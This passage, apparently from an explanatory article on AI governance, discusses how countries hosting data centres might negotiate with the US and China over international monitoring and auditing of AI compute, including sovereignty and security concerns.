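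Hosts have unequal bargaining power. The United States can make checks a condition of selling chips, and a country that wants Nvidia's best products may have to accept them. China has less to withhold as long as it exports few advanced chips. The two powers are also building rival groups, China's World AI Cooperation Organization and America's Pax Silica supply-chain initiative. A scheme run by either would probably lack some important hosts.

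After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, a host country might reasonably ask both powers to promise in return not to attack any data centre it opened to monitoring. It would also have to protect its own secrets, since government records and banking systems may be in the same buildings as foreign AI. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technology does. A host would find it easier to admit auditors approved by both powers than officials from either one.
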